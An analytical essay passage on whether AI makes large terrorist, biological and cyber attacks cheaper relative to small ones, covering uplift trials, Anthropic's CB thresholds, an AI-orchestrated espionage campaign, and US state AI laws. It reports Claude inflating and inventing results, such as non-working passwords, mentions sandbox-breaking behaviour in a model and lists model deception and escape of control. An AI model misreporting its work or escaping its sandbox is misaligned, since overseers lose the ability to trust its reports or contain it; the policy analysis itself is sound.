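A large attack requires people, skill, time, materials, a way to reach the victims and effort to stay hidden. AI would lower β if it reduced the requirements that matter most for large attacks, but not if it reduced all of them by the same proportion. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI greatly reduces some of these requirements and hardly reduces others.

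### People

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian argue that AI lets individuals and small groups do work that used to take more people, expertise, time and money. In Woo's model, every extra member adds a chance of a leak, so a plot that needs ten people has about a 5% chance of getting past the police. If software did the work of nine of them, the remaining plotter would have a 74% chance.

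If the ten-person plot did ten times the damage of an ordinary lone attack, Woo's figures would put β at about 2.2. If software then replaced five of the ten members, the large attack would use 17 times as many people per completed plot as the lone attack, and β would drop to about 1.2. If it replaced nine, the large attack would use no more people per completed plot than the lone attack, and β between those two sizes would be zero.

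The thought experiment assumes that plots leak only through the people who know about them. But in the American plot records, the number of known preparatory acts predicted failure better than the number of participants did, and a plotter who replaces accomplices with software still has to carry out all the physical acts. Suppose a plot takes twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. It has a 36% chance of avoiding exposure. If software removes the eight steps that can be done at a desk, that chance rises to 54%. On these numbers, AI makes the plot one and a half times as likely to succeed, instead of fifteen times.

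In the known cases of violent plotters using AI, it seems to have helped with some steps of the plot rather than replaced people. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly found that the main person accused of a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had consulted YouTube and ChatGPT. American police described an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which ChatGPT helped someone build an explosive device. In both cases, the person asked a chatbot for information, and software did not do the work of a team.

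### Skill

In the earlier example of an attack that needs three rare skills, only one potential recruit in 8,000 had all three. If software supplied one of the skills, one recruit in 400 could do the rest alone. If it supplied two, one in twenty could.

It is harder to establish whether software can supply a practical skill, as opposed to information about it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on this question. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched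 off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the group without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

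Their other measures slightly favour AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. The clearest gain was in cell culture (growing living cells in a laboratory), where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes no effect, and it makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of the time.

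Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that manual technique is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the group without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it probably understates what AI adds to a novice's skill in late 2026, after more than a year of further progress. But it overstates what a novice could achieve alone, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and so left out the work of acquiring materials and setting one up.

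Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

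In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the same two thresholds, again with some uncertainty, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted that the September decision depended heavily on evaluations that people must run by hand. These evaluations are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos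 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

Anthropic's judgements don't contradict the trial. CB-1 describes the help a model can give, whereas Hong and colleagues counted the people who finished. A model could give real help to novices who nearly all fail anyway. Both thresholds concern the fixed cost of unconventional weapons, which defeated Aum Shinrikyo. A model at CB-1 lets more people try to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 would matter most to a group with money and staff but no outstanding scientists, which fairly describes several groups that have tried.

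### Planning time

At the arrest risk in Kaplan's data, a jihadist plot of average length (270 days) would escape arrest about 45% of the time. If AI halved the plot's length, that figure would rise to 67%.

The effect is larger in Clauset and colleagues' planning model, where β is proportional to the time a plot needs to reach a given severity. β is about 1.38 for the worldwide record, so if AI cut that time by 28%, β would fall to 1. If AI halved the time, β would fall to 0.69, and large attacks would cost less per victim than small ones.

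So a moderate time saving could reverse the cost of scale if it applied to all of the preparation. If desk work takes up 40% of the time and AI halves that part alone, β falls only to 1.1. Planning time has no role in the merging model, which fits the same attack data, so faster planning would change nothing in that model.

Measured savings on physical work have been modest. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, but they were not significantly faster at anything else. Savings have been much larger in attacks on computers, where nearly all the preparation is desk work.

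### Materials, delivery and concealment

In one of the laboratory tasks, the group with AI first requested supplies sooner than the other group but did not request the right ones more often. Even with perfect advice, a plotter would still have to obtain the materials, which is harder than getting the advice.

AI may help most when a group already has the equipment and people it needs and lacks only knowledge. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives the hypothetical example of militants who capture military equipment and use AI to translate manuals they couldn't otherwise read.

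Delivery depends on how people behave under pressure. CSIS points out that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and that untrained people often fail at the moment of violence. Advice beforehand can't do much about panic, but machines that act for the attacker could, and AI is getting better at controlling machines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests. (Fable is the public version of the model and has stronger safeguards than Mythos.) Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that, on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable beat the other leading models and most AI systems built specifically to control robots. In Anthropic's demonstration, robots controlled by the model unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. These tasks are far from weeks of skilled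 laboratory work, but they weaken any argument that physical steps will always need a person.

AI makes plots both easier and harder to hide. A plotter who uses AI in place of accomplices has fewer people who can talk, though whoever runs the AI system may notice what the plotter asks it. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the police to use AI to spot suspicious purchases and unusual travel, and to connect records held in separate databases. Plots with many physical steps leave the most traces of this kind. Suppose better detection raises the risk of being caught at each step from 5% to 7%. A plot with two steps then goes undetected 86% of the time instead of 90%, while a plot with twelve goes undetected 42% of the time instead of 54%. Police use of AI would therefore hinder large attacks more than small ones.

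### Attacks on computers

Attackers who break into computers need few physical materials and don't have to travel to the victim. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude, its AI model, to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

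Anthropic reports that in one stage, the software worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the software worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If an intrusion needed only those two stages, one person could supervise between 16 and nearly 70 intrusions in an eight-hour day. The real number must have been lower, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

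If people do 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. This greatly lowers the cost per target but doesn't lower β. Thirty targets still take about thirty times as much supervision as one, so the total cost stays proportional to the number of targets. Only if the attackers stopped checking and approving the AI's work would the total cost barely rise with each new target, as it does for a worm.

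Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to run operations of this size. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well resourced and state-backed. It is much better evidence that AI can do most of the work of skilled attackers.

A month later, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separated three kinds of uplift that are easy to run together. Two of them have formulas:

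efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI / probability of success without AI

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

The third kind, target uplift, is an increase in attackers' ability to go after larger, richer and better-defended victims, and it has no single formula. Efficacy uplift lowers the cost per completed attack, and volume uplift raises the number of attacks. Neither changes β if it is the same for small and large targets, but target uplift would lower β.

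The paper estimated these quantities for nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. With the AI of October 2025, total expected harm rose in seven of the nine, with the largest rise for phishing. The volume of attacks generally rose too, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for the extra harm. According to the estimates, the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure limited how often each attacker could strike.

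The results for target uplift were mixed. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the models predicted that AI would draw more gangs to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, they predicted that the number of attackers who aimed at large targets would grow faster than the number who aimed at small ones, especially with AI good enough to solve every task in the benchmarks. Even so, successful attacks on large targets would increase less than successful attacks on small ones.

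These figures are rough, and the paper calls them illustrative. Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts made the rest. Where both estimated the same attack, the humans expected a much larger rise in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The risk models also leave out any improvement in defence. The simulated experts predicted that AI would slightly hinder the most skilled state spies, mainly by adding friction to their work. That already looks doubtful, because the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught had handed most of its work to AI.

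By the spring of 2026 the models had improved a great deal. In April Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding software flaws from building attacks that exploit them. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

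The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much of the rise could reflect more searching rather than a better model. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new one's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better, which saves human time.

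For very large attacks, the ability to run a long operation probably matters more than either of these skills, as GovAI found for the power grid. This ability has also improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of these simulations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster rate.

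The feared wave of attacks did not immediately follow the release of Mythos Preview. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists were calmer than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stressed that skilled people still had to direct such models and check their results. But a month is a short time, and defenders had the most capable model. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities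 from malicious users.

Defenders have used the time to look for flaws in their own code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, as saying that each round of checking with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. This is the later phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when the defender has already found most of the flaws an attacker could use. But Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws in Mozilla's code as Mythos 5.1 had, so many were still left to find.

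### More small attacks, or larger ones?

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to dramatically increase sophisticated attacks. They argue that terrorist groups usually stick to familiar methods because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the whole organisation. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and they work well enough for most purposes. Large operations also need trust, money and practical experience, which AI doesn't provide. They think AI will matter at least as much for propaganda, recruitment and fraud as for the attacks themselves.

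They also quote other terrorism scholars, who complain that claims about AI are "often shaped by speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". This scepticism has some historical support. American leaders were warning of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists in 2009, and nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. But demonstrated use is a slow indicator, and most of the sceptics' evidence comes from plots that began before the current models existed.

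Brobst agrees that conventional violence is the most likely use of AI but expects it to become much deadlier. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, for which he counts five deaths, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares a shooting in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the gap within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The comparison of the bombings is stronger, because both were mainly the work of two men, so the number of attackers can't explain the difference. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Paris attackers were a larger team with an organisation behind them. Brobst also chose both pairs to illustrate his point, and luck and the choice of target could explain part of either gap.

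Brobst names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failure, and Jensen and colleagues' American data allow a rough test. If AI removed every failure except foiled plots, the success rate of plots to harm four or more people would rise about fourfold, from 9.1% to 36.2%. For plots to harm fewer than four people, it would rise only from 46.1% to 58.6%.

Under that assumption, help with competence benefits larger attacks more. Plotters who aim to harm four or more people would need 1.6 times as many attempts per success as those with smaller aims, instead of about five times as many. If the larger attack does ten times the damage and each attempt costs the same, as assumed earlier, β would fall from about 0.7 to 0.2. This is an upper limit on the effect, since no chatbot can prevent all errors or changes of heart, and the calculation covers attacks far smaller than a catastrophe.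 Still, it suggests that making ordinary attackers more competent would do more than increase the number of small attacks.

The argument that AI could lead to much larger attacks depends on who the new attackers would be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay that the same person has rarely had both the ability and the wish to kill on a huge scale. People with the skills are usually highly trained and have careers and a lot to lose. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable. He thinks AI might help unskilled people of this kind the most, and he worries most about biology because biological attacks could be very destructive and are hard to defend against.

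Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that 80,000 people have the expertise for a catastrophic attack and that one person in a million wants to commit one. If experts are as likely as anyone else to want it, the expected number of people with both the ability and the desire is 0.08. If experts are ten times less likely to want it, the number is 0.008. Now suppose AI extends the ability to 80 million people, or one in a hundred. Nearly all of them are ordinary people rather than experts, so the expected number with both is about 80 in either case. The rarer the desire to attack has been among people with the ability, the larger the increase, and the less we can learn about the new risk from the historical record.

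Amodei concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, so the separation between people able to kill on a large scale and people who want to has never been complete. Despite their caution about AI, Byman and Subrahmanian share part of his concern. They consider nihilistic individuals and cults a bigger danger in this respect than political terrorists, because people with no supporters to lose have no reason to limit the killing.

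The main weakness in Amodei's argument is that ability includes persistence, which advice may not supply. Hong and colleagues' volunteers received pay, a working laboratory and safety training, and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, yet only about one in seventeen finished the core tasks. Someone too disturbed or impulsive to earn a degree may also be unable to work alone for months, however good the advice. This limit offers protection only while AI advises and a person has to do the work. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign could leave most of the work to software, but nobody has yet shown that this is possible in a laboratory.

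## What follows for preventing catastrophic misuse?

If the cost of an attack rises faster than its damage, AI should make small attacks more common before it makes very large ones possible. Governments and companies would then see the danger growing and have time to respond. If the cost of some kind of attack doesn't rise with its damage, the first successful attack could also be the most damaging, and rules adopted only after evidence of harm would come too late.

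### Would small attacks come first?

The power law for past attacks gives a rough idea of how much warning to expect. With the worldwide exponent of 2.38, the first attack to kill more than a hundred people has about a 4% chance of killing more than a thousand. The second column uses 1.5, the very uncertain estimate for chemical and biological attacks.

| Chance that the first attack to kill at least 100 people kills | α = 2.38 | α = 1.5 |
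|---|---|---|
| at least 1,000 | 4% | 32% |
| at least 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| at least 100,000 | 0.007% | 3% |

A policy of watching for small attacks and tightening the rules as they multiply would almost always provide a warning with the higher exponent. With the lower one, there would be no warning about a third of the time before an attack that kills a thousand people. These odds are the same whether large attacks are rare because they cost more or because few people want to carry them out, but only if AI doesn't change the exponent.

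The shape of the cost curve also determines how much a protective measure achieves. Suppose stricter checks at a step no large attack can avoid make large attacks ten times as expensive. With β = 1.5, an attacker on a fixed budget can then kill 4.6 times fewer people in one attack. The attacker could turn to small attacks, but few groups have kept up a long campaign of them under effective policing. If an attack instead costs a flat 100,000 units regardless of its damage, the same checks raise the cost to a million. An attacker with 500,000 units can no longer carry it out, while one with two million can do as much damage as before. Raising a flat cost therefore prevents a catastrophe only if nobody who wants to carry out the attack can still afford it.

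### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a line far below catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

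- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They choose their own thresholds for when a model's abilities become dangerous, so the law's figures determine which risks the framework must cover but do not directly prohibit any model.

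An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. It originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The replacement text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

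At the worldwide exponent, about 2.6 times as many attacks kill at least 50 people as kill at least 100. The lower threshold therefore covers many more ordinary attacks, and counting serious injuries adds still more, but it doesn't cover harm spread across many small incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That total is more than sixteen times the $1 billion legal threshold, but the average loss was about $19,000, so a single incident would need more than 50,000 such losses to reach the threshold. Neither law explains when a series of related attacks counts as one incident, and the same ambiguity makes counts of mass-casualty attacks disagree.

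The condition about human oversight leaves another gap. People approved the main decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. If a similar operation did $2 billion in damage, the definition might exclude it because its organisers were involved.

The reporting rules also miss much of the early warning that small misuse could provide. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that injures someone. Misuse by a person generally counts only if the harm is already catastrophic. If someone used a model's advice to kill three people, neither law would normally require a report, even though a rise in such cases is the signal to watch for if an attack's cost rises faster than its damage.

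### What companies have committed to

The leading companies define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the frameworks in force in the spring of 2026.

| Company and date of framework | Known biological or chemical weapons | New or far more destructive ones | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | No threshold |
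| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can do all the work itself | Lower level: removing bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations". Higher level: planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

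OpenAI's lower threshold for cyberattacks comes closest to testing β, because it concerns what stops attackers from scaling up. But a model could remove a bottleneck by making each target cheaper to attack, and cost would still be proportional to the number of targets.

In April 2026, two models reached similar levels of ability under different company commitments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had dropped its category for cyberattacks in February, so no written threshold applied to the more capable model. Anthropic restricted access to it anyway, but without a threshold, outsiders could not have counted on that.

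*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum under which companies would add safeguards as soon as a model can complete that simulation at all with a fixed amount of computing. Both models would have crossed this threshold. Companies would then act on a test result instead of waiting for a real attack, which is necessary for prevention if the first real attack may be the largest. In biology, no test yet combines coverage of the whole chain of work, room for models to improve, and confirmation by outsiders.

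### Harm that takes a lot of use

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that large-scale cybercrime through a company's model is less likely to take society by surprise than a biological attack. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not vastly better than them must do most of its extra harm by making their labour cheaper. Enormous damage would therefore require an enormous amount of use. Society would probably notice the damage as it grew, and governments or companies could then restrict access heavily. He thinks this would be a fairly small loss, because the restrictions would be needed for less than ten years.

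Biology is different because the model contributes advice. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt mostly wrote, suggests that a biological attack might require far less use of a model than mass cybercrime does. The harm would also come after the advice, when restricting access could no longer prevent it. Greenblatt doubts that AI advice makes a biological attack with more than 100 million deaths much more likely, since physical trial and error remains hard and few competent people want to kill on that scale. He acknowledges that many people who know more about the subject disagree.

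For cybercrime, the argument assumes that each victim takes some work, which is Herley's non-scalable case, where β is 1. This fits extortion and fraud, but not a self-spreading worm, which one person could build with brief use of a model. Greenblatt also wrote when GPT-4 was among the best models. His assumption about hackers' relative skill is weaker now that AI has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

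A government could also notice the harm early without preventing it. Greenblatt defines extremely large damage as costs equivalent to more than ten million deaths, so a great deal of harm could still occur below that threshold before restrictions arrive. If losses double every three months and the government takes six months to act, losses will be four times as high when the restrictions begin as when it noticed them.

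Events have supported him on political feasibility. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were American. The models returned on 1 July. The withdrawal also cut off defenders, which shows how blunt such a restriction can be.

### Choke points and limits on access

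Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide prevention into three stages. The first limits who can obtain a dangerous ability, the second stops misuse from causing harm, and the third punishes offenders and compensates victims. They prefer the later stages where they work, because limiting access also blocks legitimate uses. Limits on access are more justified when the potential harm is severe, when other measures would not be enough, and when the limits can target dangerous uses.

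Their third stage works best against superlinear harm, because punishment deters some people and defenders learn from each small attack. This stage offers much less protection against someone who doesn't expect to survive, or against a first event that kills hundreds of thousands.

Physical choke points belong to the second stage. If a catastrophic attack still requires controlled materials or specialised equipment, suppliers can check who is buying and police can investigate. These checks work about equally well whatever model the attacker used, and they don't restrict ordinary AI users. They also avoid concentrating power in a few companies and governments, as restricting access to the strongest models would. Keeping those models inside the companies would also give outsiders less chance to study them and adapt.

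This approach has to be weighed against the calculations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, in which use inside the company is the only form of release that clearly keeps expected cyber harm in an acceptable range. The conflict is sharpest for cyberattacks, because they have few physical steps to guard. For biological attacks, choke points offer more protection, so the case for broad limits on access is weaker.

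Choke points protect less when an attacker can go around them. Suppose a step can be completed by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who tries all three succeeds 27% of the time. Closing one route reduces that only to 19%, while halving the chance of success on every route reduces it to 14%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats some stages of a biological attack as having alternative routes, so estimates that assume a single route overstate how strong the barriers are. It also regards the protection from physical steps as temporary, because laboratory automation could let software do some of them.

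Speed also matters, because the authorities have time to intervene if preparation takes weeks and involves visible purchases. If one person could do everything quickly with ordinary supplies, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, choke points would fail, and the remaining options would involve much more intrusive surveillance of everybody. Nothing known about current biological threats puts them in that category, so there is good reason to strengthen choke points while they still exist.

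### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. These developers can no longer see how people use the model or cut off a dangerous user's access. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users can also remove safeguards, and that nobody can undo the release if severe harm appears later.

The last step of Greenblatt's argument therefore fails for open models, because society might notice a wave of AI-assisted crime just as early but would have no central service to restrict. Redwood Research likewise states that its proposals do not help against misuse of open models. Limiting access to a company's best model protects people only until an open model catches up, but the delay is useful if defenders use it to repair software or build up medical defences.

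Open release removes one limit on volume, but running a model millions of times still takes a lot of computing hardware, which many attackers would have to rent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are, which could limit any misuse that needs a lot of computing. These checks would do little against an attacker who needs only advice.

A sensible rule would require stronger evidence of safety for releases that are harder to reverse. A company can offer a model through its own service and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so moderate evidence may be enough. Publishing the weights is permanent, so it would need stronger evidence, at least for models that could help with self-spreading harm. The drawback is that researchers and small companies would get some useful models later, or never.

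### Estimating harm that has never happened

Choosing a threshold requires some estimate of the harm it would prevent, and there are no past cases of the largest attacks to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses its harm equation to estimate the harm from each type of attack with and without AI, then takes the difference. It multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 for access through a public service, less than 1 for tighter access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

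The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. About 73% of that would come from the least skilled criminals, through phishing, email fraud and common malicious software. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

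These figures depend heavily on judgement. The paper's release factors are assumptions without sources, and its estimates do not count the help AI gives defenders. If defenders' AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the least skilled criminals, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above the $1 billion benchmark.

For catastrophic misuse, a more serious weakness is that the main calculation holds the harm per successful attack fixed. It allows AI to increase the number of attempts and their success rate, but not the size of any attack. If one attack in a thousand became a thousand times as damaging, total harm would roughly double, as it would if the number of attacks doubled, but the calculated harm would not change. The calculation therefore assumes that AI does not lower β.

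The method produces no figure for biology. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that experts have to judge the number of attempts, the success rate and the death toll, with no record to correct their judgements. The paper presents this as a finding about which evidence is missing, above all estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the first difficulty with advanced AI is imagining what could go wrong, since nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They base their method on an exercise in which the US Treasury gives insurers a detailed account of an invented terrorist attack and asks them to estimate their losses. In their version, one group writes scenarios and a separate group of underwriters, people who price insurance, estimates how often each would happen and how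 much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with losses from past events, publish the results, and repeat the process with a new scenario.

Suppose underwriters estimate that a scenario has a one in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $100 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who relies on past events and has only a one in four chance of thinking of this scenario would miss $150 million of that on average. Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters because writers may be drawn to dramatic stories, and underwriters who did not invent a story can give it a very low probability.

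Their model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate and that underwriters' errors average out to zero. They acknowledge that real attacks can come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new method. The second assumption is harder to defend, because underwriters learn from past losses and could all underestimate an unprecedented kind of attack. The model also measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate instead of the truth, so it partly assumes the benefit it is meant to show.

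Carpenter and colleagues concede that, without an actual catastrophe, there is "no reality check". Twenty years without one would barely help to distinguish between estimates that differ tenfold, since the chance of such a period is 96% if the true risk is one in 500 per year and 99.6% if it is one in 5,000. Publishing detailed scenarios also carries a risk that the calculation leaves out, since malicious readers could learn from them. For the most dangerous kinds of attack, the organisers would have to publish the estimates but keep the scenarios private, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.
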